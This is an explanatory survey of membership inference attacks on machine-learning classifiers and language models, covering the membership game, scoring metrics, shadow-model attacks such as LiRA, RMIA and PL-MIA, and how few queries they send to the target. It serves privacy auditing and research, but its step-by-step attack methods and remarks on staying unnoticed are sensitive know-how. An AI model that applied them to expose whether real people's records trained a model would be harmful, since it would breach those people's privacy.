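# Membership inference attacks: what they reveal, how their queries compare with evasion attacks, and how to defend against them

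## What are membership inference and evasion attacks?

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in a machine-learning model's training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to make a trained model misclassify an input by changing it slightly. Membership inference threatens the privacy of the people in the training data, while evasion makes the model's answers unreliable. In both cases, the attacker can often only send the model inputs, or queries, and read the results. Some membership inference attacks use much the same queries as evasion attacks, so an operator who watches for evasion may also catch membership inference.

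Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort an input into one of several classes. Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a set of examples whose correct classes the developer already knows. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on its diabetic patients' records to predict which of them will need to return to hospital, and lets outsiders query it. One outsider has a record of Alice's age, blood pressure and other measurements, but not her diagnosis. If they can establish that this record was in the training data, they learn that Alice has diabetes, because the clinic used only diabetic patients' records.

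In *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on a public diabetes dataset. The attacker had full access to the model but knew only three of a patient's ten features (race, age and gender). The attack scored between 0.58 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is too weak to settle whether any one patient was in the training data. Most attacks assume that the attacker has the whole record, which limits who can carry them out. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker must already know something about the person and uses the model to confirm that the person was in the training data.

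Before membership inference was used against machine learning, geneticists and statisticians had studied how to detect one person's genome in a pool from the pool's published statistics. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended the problem to trained classifiers, including models they built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

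### The membership game

Researchers define success in membership inference with a game. A challenger draws training records at random from a population and tosses a fair coin. The challenger adds Alice's record to the training data only if the coin lands heads, then trains the model and gives the attacker Alice's record and access to the model. The attacker wins by correctly guessing how the coin landed.

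Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, reason from these two possible worlds to design their attack. In their formal definition, which follows Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, the challenger instead trains the model first, and the coin then decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh one from the same population (a non-member). Blind guessing wins half the time in either version.

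Two rates describe how well the attacker plays. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Yeom and colleagues combine them into a single number, the membership advantage:

advantage = 2 × (probability of winning) − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate

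Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and perfect play an advantage of 1.

Members and non-members should come from the same population. If the non-members came from another hospital or a later year, an attacker could tell the two groups apart without using the model, and a high score would not measure what the model leaks. Yeom and colleagues show that in their version of the game, the record alone carries no information about the coin flip, so any advantage must come from the model.

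### Why training records stand out

Training reduces the model's loss on the training records, where loss measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. It does not directly reduce the loss on other records. A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data from the same population, and the simplest sign of this is the gap between its training and test accuracy.

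An attacker can exploit the gap between training and test accuracy by calling a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attack's true positive rate is then the model's training accuracy, and its false positive rate is the test accuracy. Its advantage, the difference between these two rates, therefore equals the accuracy gap. Yeom and colleagues prove a general form of this result for any loss with an upper limit.

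Shokri and colleagues measured the precision of their attack on models trained through Google's service. Precision is the share of records the attack called members that really were members. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would give 50%.

| What the model predicts | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above or below $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
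| Shopping style, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping style, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping style, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Main hospital procedure, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

However, the model leaks more than the accuracy gap suggests. On the 100-class shopping model, calling every correctly classified record a member would give a precision of only about 60%. Shokri and colleagues reached 93.5% by comparing the probabilities that the model returned with the behaviour of shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data.

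A model with a smaller gap can still be more vulnerable. In the same study, the Google model had a gap of 34 percentage points, while one of the Amazon models trained on the same purchase data had a gap of about 50, yet the attack was more precise against the Google model. Carlini and colleagues later found that one image classifier could be 100 times as vulnerable as another with an identical gap. In their experiments, more accurate models also tended to be easier to attack, so good engineering alone may not remove the problem.

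Memorisation accounts for part of this. A model memorises a record when its weights depend on details unique to that record. Very large models can do this and still perform well on new data. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear regression on normally distributed data, vulnerability to membership inference rises with the number of parameters. Its experiments show the same behaviour in more complex models. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that deliberately plants membership information in the model's answers to certain secret queries, while the model generalises almost as well as before. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for a leak, but a model can also leak without it.

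Membership inference also exposes some people in the data more than others. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000 and compared models trained with and without them. Ordinary images had little effect on the models. Images from a slightly different source had more, and images with deliberately wrong labels had the most, because a model is unlikely to give the wrong answer unless it was trained on that example. By analogy, a patient with a rare combination of conditions is at greater risk than a typical patient. Differential privacy addresses this directly by setting a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training.

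Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that success against an overfitted model shows little about real risk, because developers avoid overfitting anyway. They count only attacks on models with a gap of 10 percentage points or less. Most of the more striking results in the table above come from models well above that limit.

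### Evasion and the decision boundary

Each possible input to a classifier is a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. An evasion attacker starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and looks for a nearby point on the other side of the boundary.

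*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gives two medical examples from earlier work. A fraudulent insurance claim might pass because a model wrongly scores it as low risk, and an automated screening tool might fail to flag a scan that has been altered too slightly for a clinician to notice.

To find the crossing point, an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to each feature raises the loss, and apply all these changes in one step. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can start in one class and move towards another in small steps until the answer flips. Eniolade uses a simple walk of this kind as a security test. The test starts from 50 records, takes up to 100 steps from each, and counts the steps needed to reach the boundary. A higher average means the model is harder to evade.

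A membership inference attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the model's training data, while an evasion attacker tries to make the model give a wrong answer. In membership inference, the model's answer on the record may be perfectly correct. Evasion doesn't require the attacker to know whose data the model was trained on. An evasion attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, because the answer changes, but a membership inference attacker gets only a probability and usually has no way to check it. The US standards agency NIST lists evasion and privacy attacks as separate classes, along with poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

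Training records often lie farther from a model's decision boundary than other records do, so a record's distance from the boundary can be evidence that the model was trained on it. To measure that distance, a membership inference attacker has to search for the boundary much as an evasion attacker would.

### What the attacker can see

MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of lecture notes, describes a hospital that publishes a patient-risk model for other hospitals to download. Anyone can then inspect the weights and run the model as often as they like without the hospital seeing their queries. Security researchers call this white-box access. If the hospital instead keeps the model on its own server and only answers queries, outsiders have black-box access, and the hospital can log what they send.

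Black-box access also varies in what the service returns. Many services return a confidence score for each class, for example 0.92 for "will return to hospital" and 0.08 for "will not". An attack that uses these scores is a score-based attack. Other services return only the final answer, and an attack that uses only this answer is a label-only attack. It gets less information from each query, so it often needs more queries.

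An attacker can infer membership even when a device reports no output, because the computation itself can leak information. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, measured the power that small processors drew while running a classifier. They separated members from non-members using these measurements alone, with a score of up to 0.907 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as in the diabetes test. Their attack did better than a label-only attack in 11 of 16 set-ups. It requires physical access to the device and a second device with the same hardware to practise on, so it does not threaten a model on a remote server.

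Besides having access to the model, the attacker in the standard game knows the record's correct class and can draw other records from the same population, which allows them to train shadow models. An attack's query budget is the number of queries it sends to the target model for each record it tests. Some of Shokri and colleagues' attacks need only one query per record. Jebreel and colleagues class budgets of up to 100 as low and those above 500 as high, and note that larger budgets make detection more likely.

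### How to score an attack

The obvious score for an attack is balanced accuracy, which is how often it is right on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks to explain why this score is misleading. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses blindly about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, the first attack exposes ten of them with certainty, while the second is practically useless against any of them.

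Conversely, an attack can beat chance on average without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier to 92% test accuracy, 8 percentage points below its training accuracy, and ran a simple attack that labels an image a member if the classifier's loss on it is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled non-members, it was always right.

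The area under the curve (AUC), a more refined measure, has a similar weakness. Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels records that score above a chosen threshold as members. A stricter threshold lowers both the true and the false positive rate. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so it gives weight to those at which the attack mislabels half or more of all non-members as members. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The imaginary attack that is certain about 0.1% of people has an AUC of only about 0.51.

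Carlini and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and report the true positive rate at that level. By this measure, the simple loss attack found no members. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same measure as its main standard for privacy audits, on the grounds that averages hide severe leaks for unusual records. Monitors that look for attacks also have true and false positive rates, where a true positive is an attack that the monitor flags and a false positive is an innocent user whom it flags.

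Many studies still rely on the averages. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, compared four recent studies of attacks on language models and found that AUC was the most common measure, with reported values from about 0.5 to about 0.7. They ask researchers to report true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% or less. They also object to test sets assembled after the model was trained, because members and non-members may differ in topic or date, and an attack can score well by recognising that difference. The membership game avoids this flaw by drawing both groups from one population. Baidoo and Diboo also propose a combined score, but they illustrate it with made-up weights and do not test it, so it is less well supported than their criticism.

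Too many of an attack's accusations can be false even when its false positive rate is low, because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might ask about. Jebreel and colleagues assume that one candidate in ten is a member and require at least 95% of the attacker's accusations to be correct. The strongest attack in Carlini and colleagues' study found 8.4% of members in a standard set of small images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among 10,000 candidates, 1,000 of them members, it would make 84 correct accusations and 9 false ones. That is 90% precision, below the 95% requirement. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, more than half of the accusations would be false. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the same attack still found 2.2% of members. With one member in ten, it would identify 22 members instead of 84, but its precision would be above 99%.

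## How do attacks use the confidence scores a model returns?

The attack that found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. Carlini and colleagues built it from older, weaker attacks, and several newer attacks build on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes how most of these attacks work. The attacker sends a record to the target model, turns the answer into a single number, usually related to the loss, and calls the record a member if the number passes a threshold. Early attacks used the same threshold for every record, and setting a separate threshold for each record made them much stronger.

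### The loss threshold

The simplest attack comes from Yeom and colleagues. If p is the probability that the model gives to a record's correct class, the usual loss is

loss = −log(p)

An attacker can compute a record's loss as −ln p, where p is the confidence the model gives to the correct label. A record with p = 0.98 has a loss of 0.02, and one with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The attacker predicts that every record with a loss below a chosen threshold was in the training data. This attack doesn't require shadow models.

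When Carlini and colleagues tested a single loss threshold on an image classifier, it did no better than guessing at any false positive rate below 20%, because some records are easier for a model than others. They trained 1,024 models on random parts of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and compared each image's loss in models trained with and without it. Some images had a low loss even in models trained without them, while others kept a fairly high loss even in models trained on them. A single threshold therefore mistakes easy non-members for members and misses difficult members.

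### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues used the whole list of probabilities that the model returns, one for each class. Their attacker first collects records that resemble the target model's training data, then trains shadow models on them, ideally with the same commercial service that produced the target. The researchers used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset.

The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can query it with those records and an equal number of others, and label the resulting lists of probabilities "in" or "out". They then train a separate classifier, called an attack model, for each class to tell "in" lists from "out" lists, because the probabilities follow a different pattern in each class. To test Alice's record, the attacker sends it to the target model and feeds the resulting probabilities into the attack model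 for the record's class.

The shadow-model attack reached 93.5% precision against Google's 100-class shopping model. Against Amazon's model for the same task, the median precision across classes was 74% with default settings and 84% with a configuration that allowed up to 100 passes over the training data instead of 10. On the Texas hospital records, precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them. The attacker does not need real records to train the shadow models. With records synthesised by querying the target, the attack was still 90% accurate against Google's shopping model.

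These models were mostly overfitted. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on a better-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, it found only 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its balanced accuracy was 59.6%, against 59.4% for the loss threshold, so the attack's extra training added very little. The attack model learns what members of a class generally look like, and a non-member that is easy to classify can look the same.

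In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues instead used shadow models to set a threshold for each record, halfway between its average loss in models trained with it and its average loss in models trained without it. In the same CIFAR-10 test, this attack found 1.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its balanced accuracy was only 56.3%, however, so the loss threshold ranked higher by that measure.

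### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA also compares each record with itself, but it takes into account how much the shadow models vary as well as their averages. To test Alice's record, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Train shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with Alice's record and half without it.
2. Query every shadow model with her record and note p, the probability of the correct class.
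3. Convert each p to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a normal curve to the "in" values and another to the "out" values, using the mean and standard deviation of each group.
5. Query the target model with her record, convert its p in the same way, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.

The attacker calls Alice a member if this result, the likelihood ratio, exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, shows that a test of this form finds the most members possible at a given false positive rate if the two curves are correct.

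Step 3 converts the probabilities so that normal curves fit them better. A confident model's probabilities crowd together just below 1, the maximum, and the conversion spreads them out, so 0.98 becomes 3.89 and 0.998 becomes 6.21. Fitted curves also let the attacker estimate how likely very rare events are from a modest number of models. With 256 shadow models, an attacker who only counted how many gave a more confident answer could not aim for a false positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

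Suppose the target model gives Alice's correct class a probability of 0.98, which converts to log-odds of 3.89. The shadow models trained with her record average 4, those trained without it average 1.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. At 3.89, the "in" curve has a height of 0.397 and the "out" curve a height of 0.023, so the ratio is about 17 to 1 in favour of membership.

Bob's record is so typical that the shadow models' average logit is 3.8 when trained without it and 4 when trained with it. If the target also gives his correct class a probability of 0.98, a logit of about 3.9, the likelihood ratio is about 1, which is no evidence for or against membership. A loss threshold would treat Alice and Bob identically because their losses are the same.

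The probability that Alice is a member depends on how common members are as well as on the ratio, so a ratio of 17 to 1 doesn't make her membership almost certain. If one candidate in ten is a member, the ratio raises the probability for Alice from 10% to about 65%. If one in a hundred is, it raises the probability from 1% to about 15%.

Carlini and colleagues added the parts of LiRA one at a time to see which of them mattered on CIFAR-10:

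| Version of the attack | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% |
| Add a separate threshold for each record | 1.7% |
| Add the conversion to log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.9% |
| Add the normal curves | 5.6% |
| Add queries with variants of the image | 8.4% |

Without separate thresholds, the conversion and the extra queries together raised the result only to 0.1%.

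Most of the computation goes into training the shadow models. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another takes about 26 hours. The attacker can use the same models to test every record in the dataset, because each record is in the training data of half of them. The benefit of adding models tapers off above 64. With fewer than 64, the attack works better if the attacker estimates one standard deviation for all records instead of one for each.

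An attacker who doesn't know in advance whose records they will want to test can train all the shadow models without those records, then calculate how often such a model would be at least as confident as the target. For Alice, this would happen about 0.8% of the time. This offline version found 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

The attacker does not need an exact copy of the target's training process. LiRA did equally well when the shadow models shared no training data with the target, although it did worse when they were trained on images from a different source. In one test, the true positive rate fell from 5% to 4% when the shadow models' architecture differed somewhat from the target's.

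### How reliable are LiRA's accusations?

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the original set-up on CIFAR-10 and found that LiRA identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This fell to 2.7% when they trained the target model with stronger measures against overfitting, and to 0.5% when they also used transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large, general image collection.

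Meanwhile, the target's test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%. Carlini and colleagues had found that more accurate models tended to be easier to attack, but here the more accurate models leaked less. The original model's accuracy was only about 6 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, but its average loss was 71 times as high. LiRA exploits the model's excess confidence on training images, which accuracy does not measure. The stronger measures reduced the loss ratio to 1.9.

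Jebreel and Sánchez also changed how the attacker sets the threshold. Most studies choose it using the target model's scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker does not have. Jebreel and Sánchez estimated it from the shadow models alone. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate against the better-trained CIFAR-10 model averaged 0.033%. Precision, the share of accusations that were correct, averaged 91% when one in ten candidates was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was. Against the model with transfer learning, precision was 71% even with one member in ten. All three precision figures are below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require in their review. Precision stayed much higher against the original, overconfident models.

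At very low false positive rates, the set of records that LiRA flagged as training data also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable. An auditor who wants to know which patients are at risk should therefore not rely on the list of flagged records from a single run.

In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) present MIAFdR, a method that works on top of an existing attack to limit its false discovery rate. This rate is the expected share of records labelled as members that are not members, so a limit of 5% corresponds to 95% precision. The attacker sets aside some calibration records and trains no shadow model on them. For each candidate record, the attacker calculates the share of calibration scores that look at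 least as much like a member's as the candidate's does. A small share suggests that the candidate is a member.

Among thousands of candidates, however, some will have a small share by chance. To correct for this, the attacker sorts the shares and, in essence, multiplies the smallest by the number of candidates, the second smallest by half that number, the third by a third of it, and so on. The attacker then labels as members only the candidates whose corrected share stays within the limit.

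Zhao and colleagues applied this to LiRA with 64 shadow models and a limit of 15%, and measured a rate of 14.5%. The correction adds almost no running time. In a test with a simpler attack on 7,000 records, it added 0.01 seconds to a run of 138 seconds. But the guarantee depends on non-members scoring alike on the shadow models and on the target, and the drifting thresholds in Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments suggest that this may fail for well-trained models. In the main tests of the limit, at least half of the candidates were members, which is much easier than when only one in ten is.

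### Newer attacks

LiRA needs many shadow models because it has to estimate how widely their answers vary for each record. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, introduced an attack called RMIA that uses only the average. The attacker divides the target model's probability for the correct class by the shadow models' average probability for that class. For Alice, that average would be about 0.87, so the ratio is 0.98/0.87, or 1.13. The attacker calculates the same ratio for a random sample of other people's records. Alice's membership score is the share of those records whose ratios are lower than hers by a chosen margin.

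Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) derived nearly the same attack in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, starting from the formula for the probability that a record is a member, given the trained model and how common members are. The exact formula takes too much computation, so they replaced the hardest part with an average over shadow models. Their attack, BASE, ranks records by the same ratio of 0.98 to 0.87, without the comparison with other people. They prove that BASE and RMIA rank records identically when RMIA's margin is set so that a record only has to match or exceed the record it is compared with.

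With eight shadow models, both attacks found 1.19% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 0.85%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they found 2.81% and LiRA found 1.60%. LiRA's true positive rate also fell proportionally more when the attacker misjudged the target. Lassila and colleagues tested this on a network of scientific papers linked by citations, using shadow models with a different architecture and training method from the target's. At a false positive rate of 1%, LiRA's true positive rate fell from 9.3% to 1.4%, and BASE's fell from 15.9% to 3.8%.

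They had more success than Jebreel and Sánchez in choosing thresholds without the target's data. They attacked ten simulated targets, averaged the thresholds that gave a false positive rate of 1%, and got actual rates of about 0.8% to 1.4% on three citation networks. But a rate of 1% is a thousand times as high as 0.001% and much easier to estimate. At 1%, an attacker who tests 10,000 people, 1,000 of them members, would wrongly identify about 90 non-members as members.

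*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, September 2026) combines LiRA and RMIA in an attack called PL-MIA. The attack calculates LiRA's likelihood ratio for Alice's record and for a sample of other people's records. This ratio uses information that RMIA leaves out, which is that confidence scores for a record tend to vary less among models trained on it than among models trained without it. RMIA also counts only whether Alice's record beats each of the others, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. PL-MIA keeps the size of each win and combines them so that a few very large wins can dominate the result.

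With 254 shadow models, the three attacks found these shares of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. CINIC-10 is a larger image dataset that includes CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 3.27% | 11.60% | 4.78% |
| RMIA | 4.35% | 12.66% | 6.83% |
| PL-MIA | 4.45% | 16.81% | 7.12% |

The largest gain came on CIFAR-100, where the target's training accuracy was 33 percentage points above its test accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues' 10-point limit on this gap would exclude that result and the one on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 8 points and PL-MIA beat RMIA by a tenth of a percentage point. Its lead was larger at a threshold strict enough to produce no false positives, with 3.43% against 2.79%. Most of PL-MIA's improvement over LiRA came from the comparison with other people's records. Keeping the size of each win added only 0.11 points to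 the CIFAR-10 result at the zero-false-positive threshold.

PL-MIA also depends heavily on having enough shadow models. With four, it found 0.01% of members on CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 0.01%, while RMIA found 3.84%. PL-MIA overtook RMIA at 64 shadow models. The strongest attack therefore depends on how many shadow models the attacker can train. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier work to argue that RMIA does not outperform LiRA once the attacker has more than 128, but Niu and colleagues found RMIA ahead on all three image sets with 254.

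### Scores for text

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To score a passage, the attacker calculates −log(p) for each token, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and averages the results. This average is the model's loss on the passage.

On its own, the loss mostly shows how predictable the passage is. Suppose a sentence about washing your hands before meals has a loss of 1, and a sentence about Alice's diagnosis has a loss of 3. A loss threshold would pick out the hand-washing sentence, which any language model would predict well. The attacker needs a reference, such as a model trained on similar text that contains neither sentence. If the reference has losses of 1 and 4, the two models predict the hand-washing sentence equally well, but the target model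 gives each token in the sentence about Alice about 2.7 times as much probability as the reference does, on average. This is evidence that the sentence about Alice was in the target's training data.

To measure how much the comparison matters, Carlini and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on half of a collection of a million sentences. The loss threshold was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while LiRA was right 65.6% of the time. But LiRA found only 1.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though the model had trained on each one 20 times. Large language models are harder targets, partly because few attackers could afford to train many shadow models of that size. Niu and colleagues suggest using smaller models, or copies of the target saved during its training, as references instead.

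### How many queries does the target receive?

The attacker trains and queries the shadow models out of the operator's sight. The target model itself receives very little:

| Attack | Shadow models in the tests above | Queries to the target for each record |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | None | 1 |
| Shokri and colleagues | 10 to 100 | 1, unless the attacker synthesises data |
| LiRA | 8 to 256 | 1 for a table row; 1 to 18 for an image |
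| RMIA and PL-MIA | 4 to 254 | 1 or a few variants, plus a shared sample of other records |
| BASE | 8 | 1 |
| Token likelihood with a reference | 1 or more | 1, if the service returns token probabilities |

MIAFdR needs no more queries than the attack it corrects. All these counts are far below 100 queries per record, which Jebreel and colleagues still consider a low budget. If the attacker sends only Alice's record, and only once, the query can look just like one from a doctor who wants a prediction for her.

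The variants in LiRA's image queries are mirrored and slightly shifted copies. Developers often add such copies to the training data, so the target may have trained on them too. With the original image alone, Carlini and colleagues found 5.6% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding the mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and 18 variants raised it to 8.4%. Using 162 brought no further gain. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can therefore send only two queries per image and find almost as many members. Random changes were less useful. An older attack that sends 100 noisy copies of each record did not find more members at low false positive rates.

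RMIA and PL-MIA also need the target model's outputs on a sample of other people's records, but the attacker can reuse these for everyone they test. With a sample of 1,000 records and 1,000 people to test, the average is two queries per person, not counting queries on variants of the records. A smaller sample saves queries but can weaken the attack. With only 25 records in the sample, RMIA did worse than LiRA at very low false positive rates.

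Synthesising data for shadow models is the exception to these low query counts. In the method of Shokri and colleagues, the attacker starts with a random record and changes several of its features at a time, querying the target after each change. The attacker keeps a change if the target's confidence in a chosen class does not fall, and continues from the last accepted record until that confidence is high enough. The attacker repeats this search for every synthetic record, so the target receives long runs of similar queries before the attacker tests any real person's record.

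## What does a successful attack reveal about the training data?

A successful membership inference attack reveals only whether a record was in the training data, and the harm depends on how the developer chose that data. At the diabetes clinic, a "yes" discloses Alice's diagnosis. If a hospital instead trained its model on everyone it had treated in ten years, a "yes" discloses only that Alice was once a patient there. A "yes" for a page copied from a public website may disclose nothing private, although the page's copyright owner may still want to know that it was used.

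An attacker who wants a fact missing from the record needs a different attack. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of Alice's record and uses the model to infer a missing detail, such as whether she smokes. This can work even if Alice was never in the training data, because the model has learned from other patients how smoking relates to the features the attacker knows. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to output training text they did not already have.

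A text can be easy to identify as a member and still be almost impossible to extract. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA on a language model with 140 million parameters, trained once on about 7 million web texts. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, 713 were members. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens.

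### Which records are exposed?

The most exposed records tend to look unlike the rest of their class, as the mislabelled images did in Carlini and colleagues' tests. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examined CIFAR-10 training images that an attack could identify at a false positive rate of 1%. Most of them lay at the edge of their class in the model's internal representation. They included a cat behind a red net and a truck with people riding on it, and the model often relied on pixels from the net or the people to make its predictions.

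In personal data, unusual records often belong to people in small groups. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) cites theory and experiments in which attacks succeeded more often against outliers and minorities. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) traces a record's risk to the combination of how unusual its features are and how badly the general pattern predicts its outcome. A very young patient with an unexpected complication would score high on both.

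Even the true positive rate is an average over all members, so it can hide the risk to these people. Suppose an attack finds half of the 100 patients with a rare condition in a dataset of 10,000, but only 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall true positive rate is about 1%, far below the 50% rate for those 100 patients. Dataset size also matters. Eniolade warns that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise their patients' records.

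Repetition exposes ordinary records too. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* using OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which it was used. The researchers paired documents by source, length and how well the model already predicted them, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They repeated the last main stage of training with the 7,814 chosen documents in place of some of the original text, and used the institute's own model, trained without those documents, for comparison.

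The attack scores a document by how much more probability the new model gives it than the twin does. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 6% of the scientific papers the researchers had inserted once. The share rose to 14% for papers inserted twice, 41% for those inserted four times and 79% for those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

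The effect of a document also fades as training continues. Hayes and colleagues found that texts used late in training were generally easier to identify than those used early. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept about 21% of their initial effect until the end, while those inserted in the last sixth kept 82%. But the early documents started with about four times the effect, because training changes the weights in larger steps at first. The two groups therefore ended up about equally easy to detect, though they might not under a different training schedule.

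The kind of text made a larger difference. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind, the attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers, again at a false positive rate of 1%. Training had raised the probability of both by similar amounts, but the posts are short and often formulaic, so their scores vary less and a small shift is easier to detect.

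### How often is an accusation correct?

Accusations become less reliable as members become rarer among the candidates, as LiRA's results on CIFAR-10 showed. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people using a slightly stronger attack, with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Half are members | One in 1,000 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50,000 | 100 |
| Members correctly accused | 5,000 | 10 |
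| Non-members wrongly accused | 50 | 100 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 99% | 9% |

If m is the share of candidates who are members, then

precision = (m × true positive rate) / (m × true positive rate + (1 − m) × false positive rate)

Most published tests resemble the first column, while an attacker who tests everyone in a city against a clinic's model is closer to the second. The attacker's prior knowledge about Alice can move her from one column to the other. If they know that she attends the clinic and that it used half of its patients' records, an accusation is close to conclusive.

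A negative result reveals much less. The attack misses nine in ten members, so when half of the candidates are members, a candidate it does not flag still has a 47% chance of being one. Nobody can use such an attack to confirm that their record was left out of the training data.

Banaei and colleagues' results show the same problem on real documents. With one threshold for all kinds of text, their attack found 3.8% of documents inserted once, at a false positive rate of 1%. If half of the candidates were members, 79% of the documents it flagged would be members. That share falls to 17% if one candidate in twenty is a member, and to 0.8% if one in 500 is. Banaei and colleagues also applied a correction like that of Zhao and colleagues, with the expected share of non-members among flagged documents limited to 5%. The attack then identified no members, even when half of the candidates were members.

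### How well do attacks work on language models?

Early results for large language models looked much better than this. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reported an AUC of 0.74 for an attack on Meta's LLaMA-30B and 0.88 for one on OpenAI's GPT-3. The members were Wikipedia passages and book excerpts from before the models' training cutoff, and the non-members were similar texts from after it. Many later studies used the same test sets or built new ones in the same way.

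In *SoK*, a review of this research, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple classifier can pass such tests without the model. Trained on word counts alone, it separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.99 on the Wikipedia test and 0.94 on the books, higher than the attacks that queried the language models. On Wikipedia, the most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023". On the books, they were fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", because contractions were formatted differently in the two groups.

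Matching the groups by date did not always help. In one set of out-of-copyright books, members and non-members had similar publication years, but the website hosting the books had changed its standard introductory text over time. When Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book, the word-count classifier still reached 0.89.

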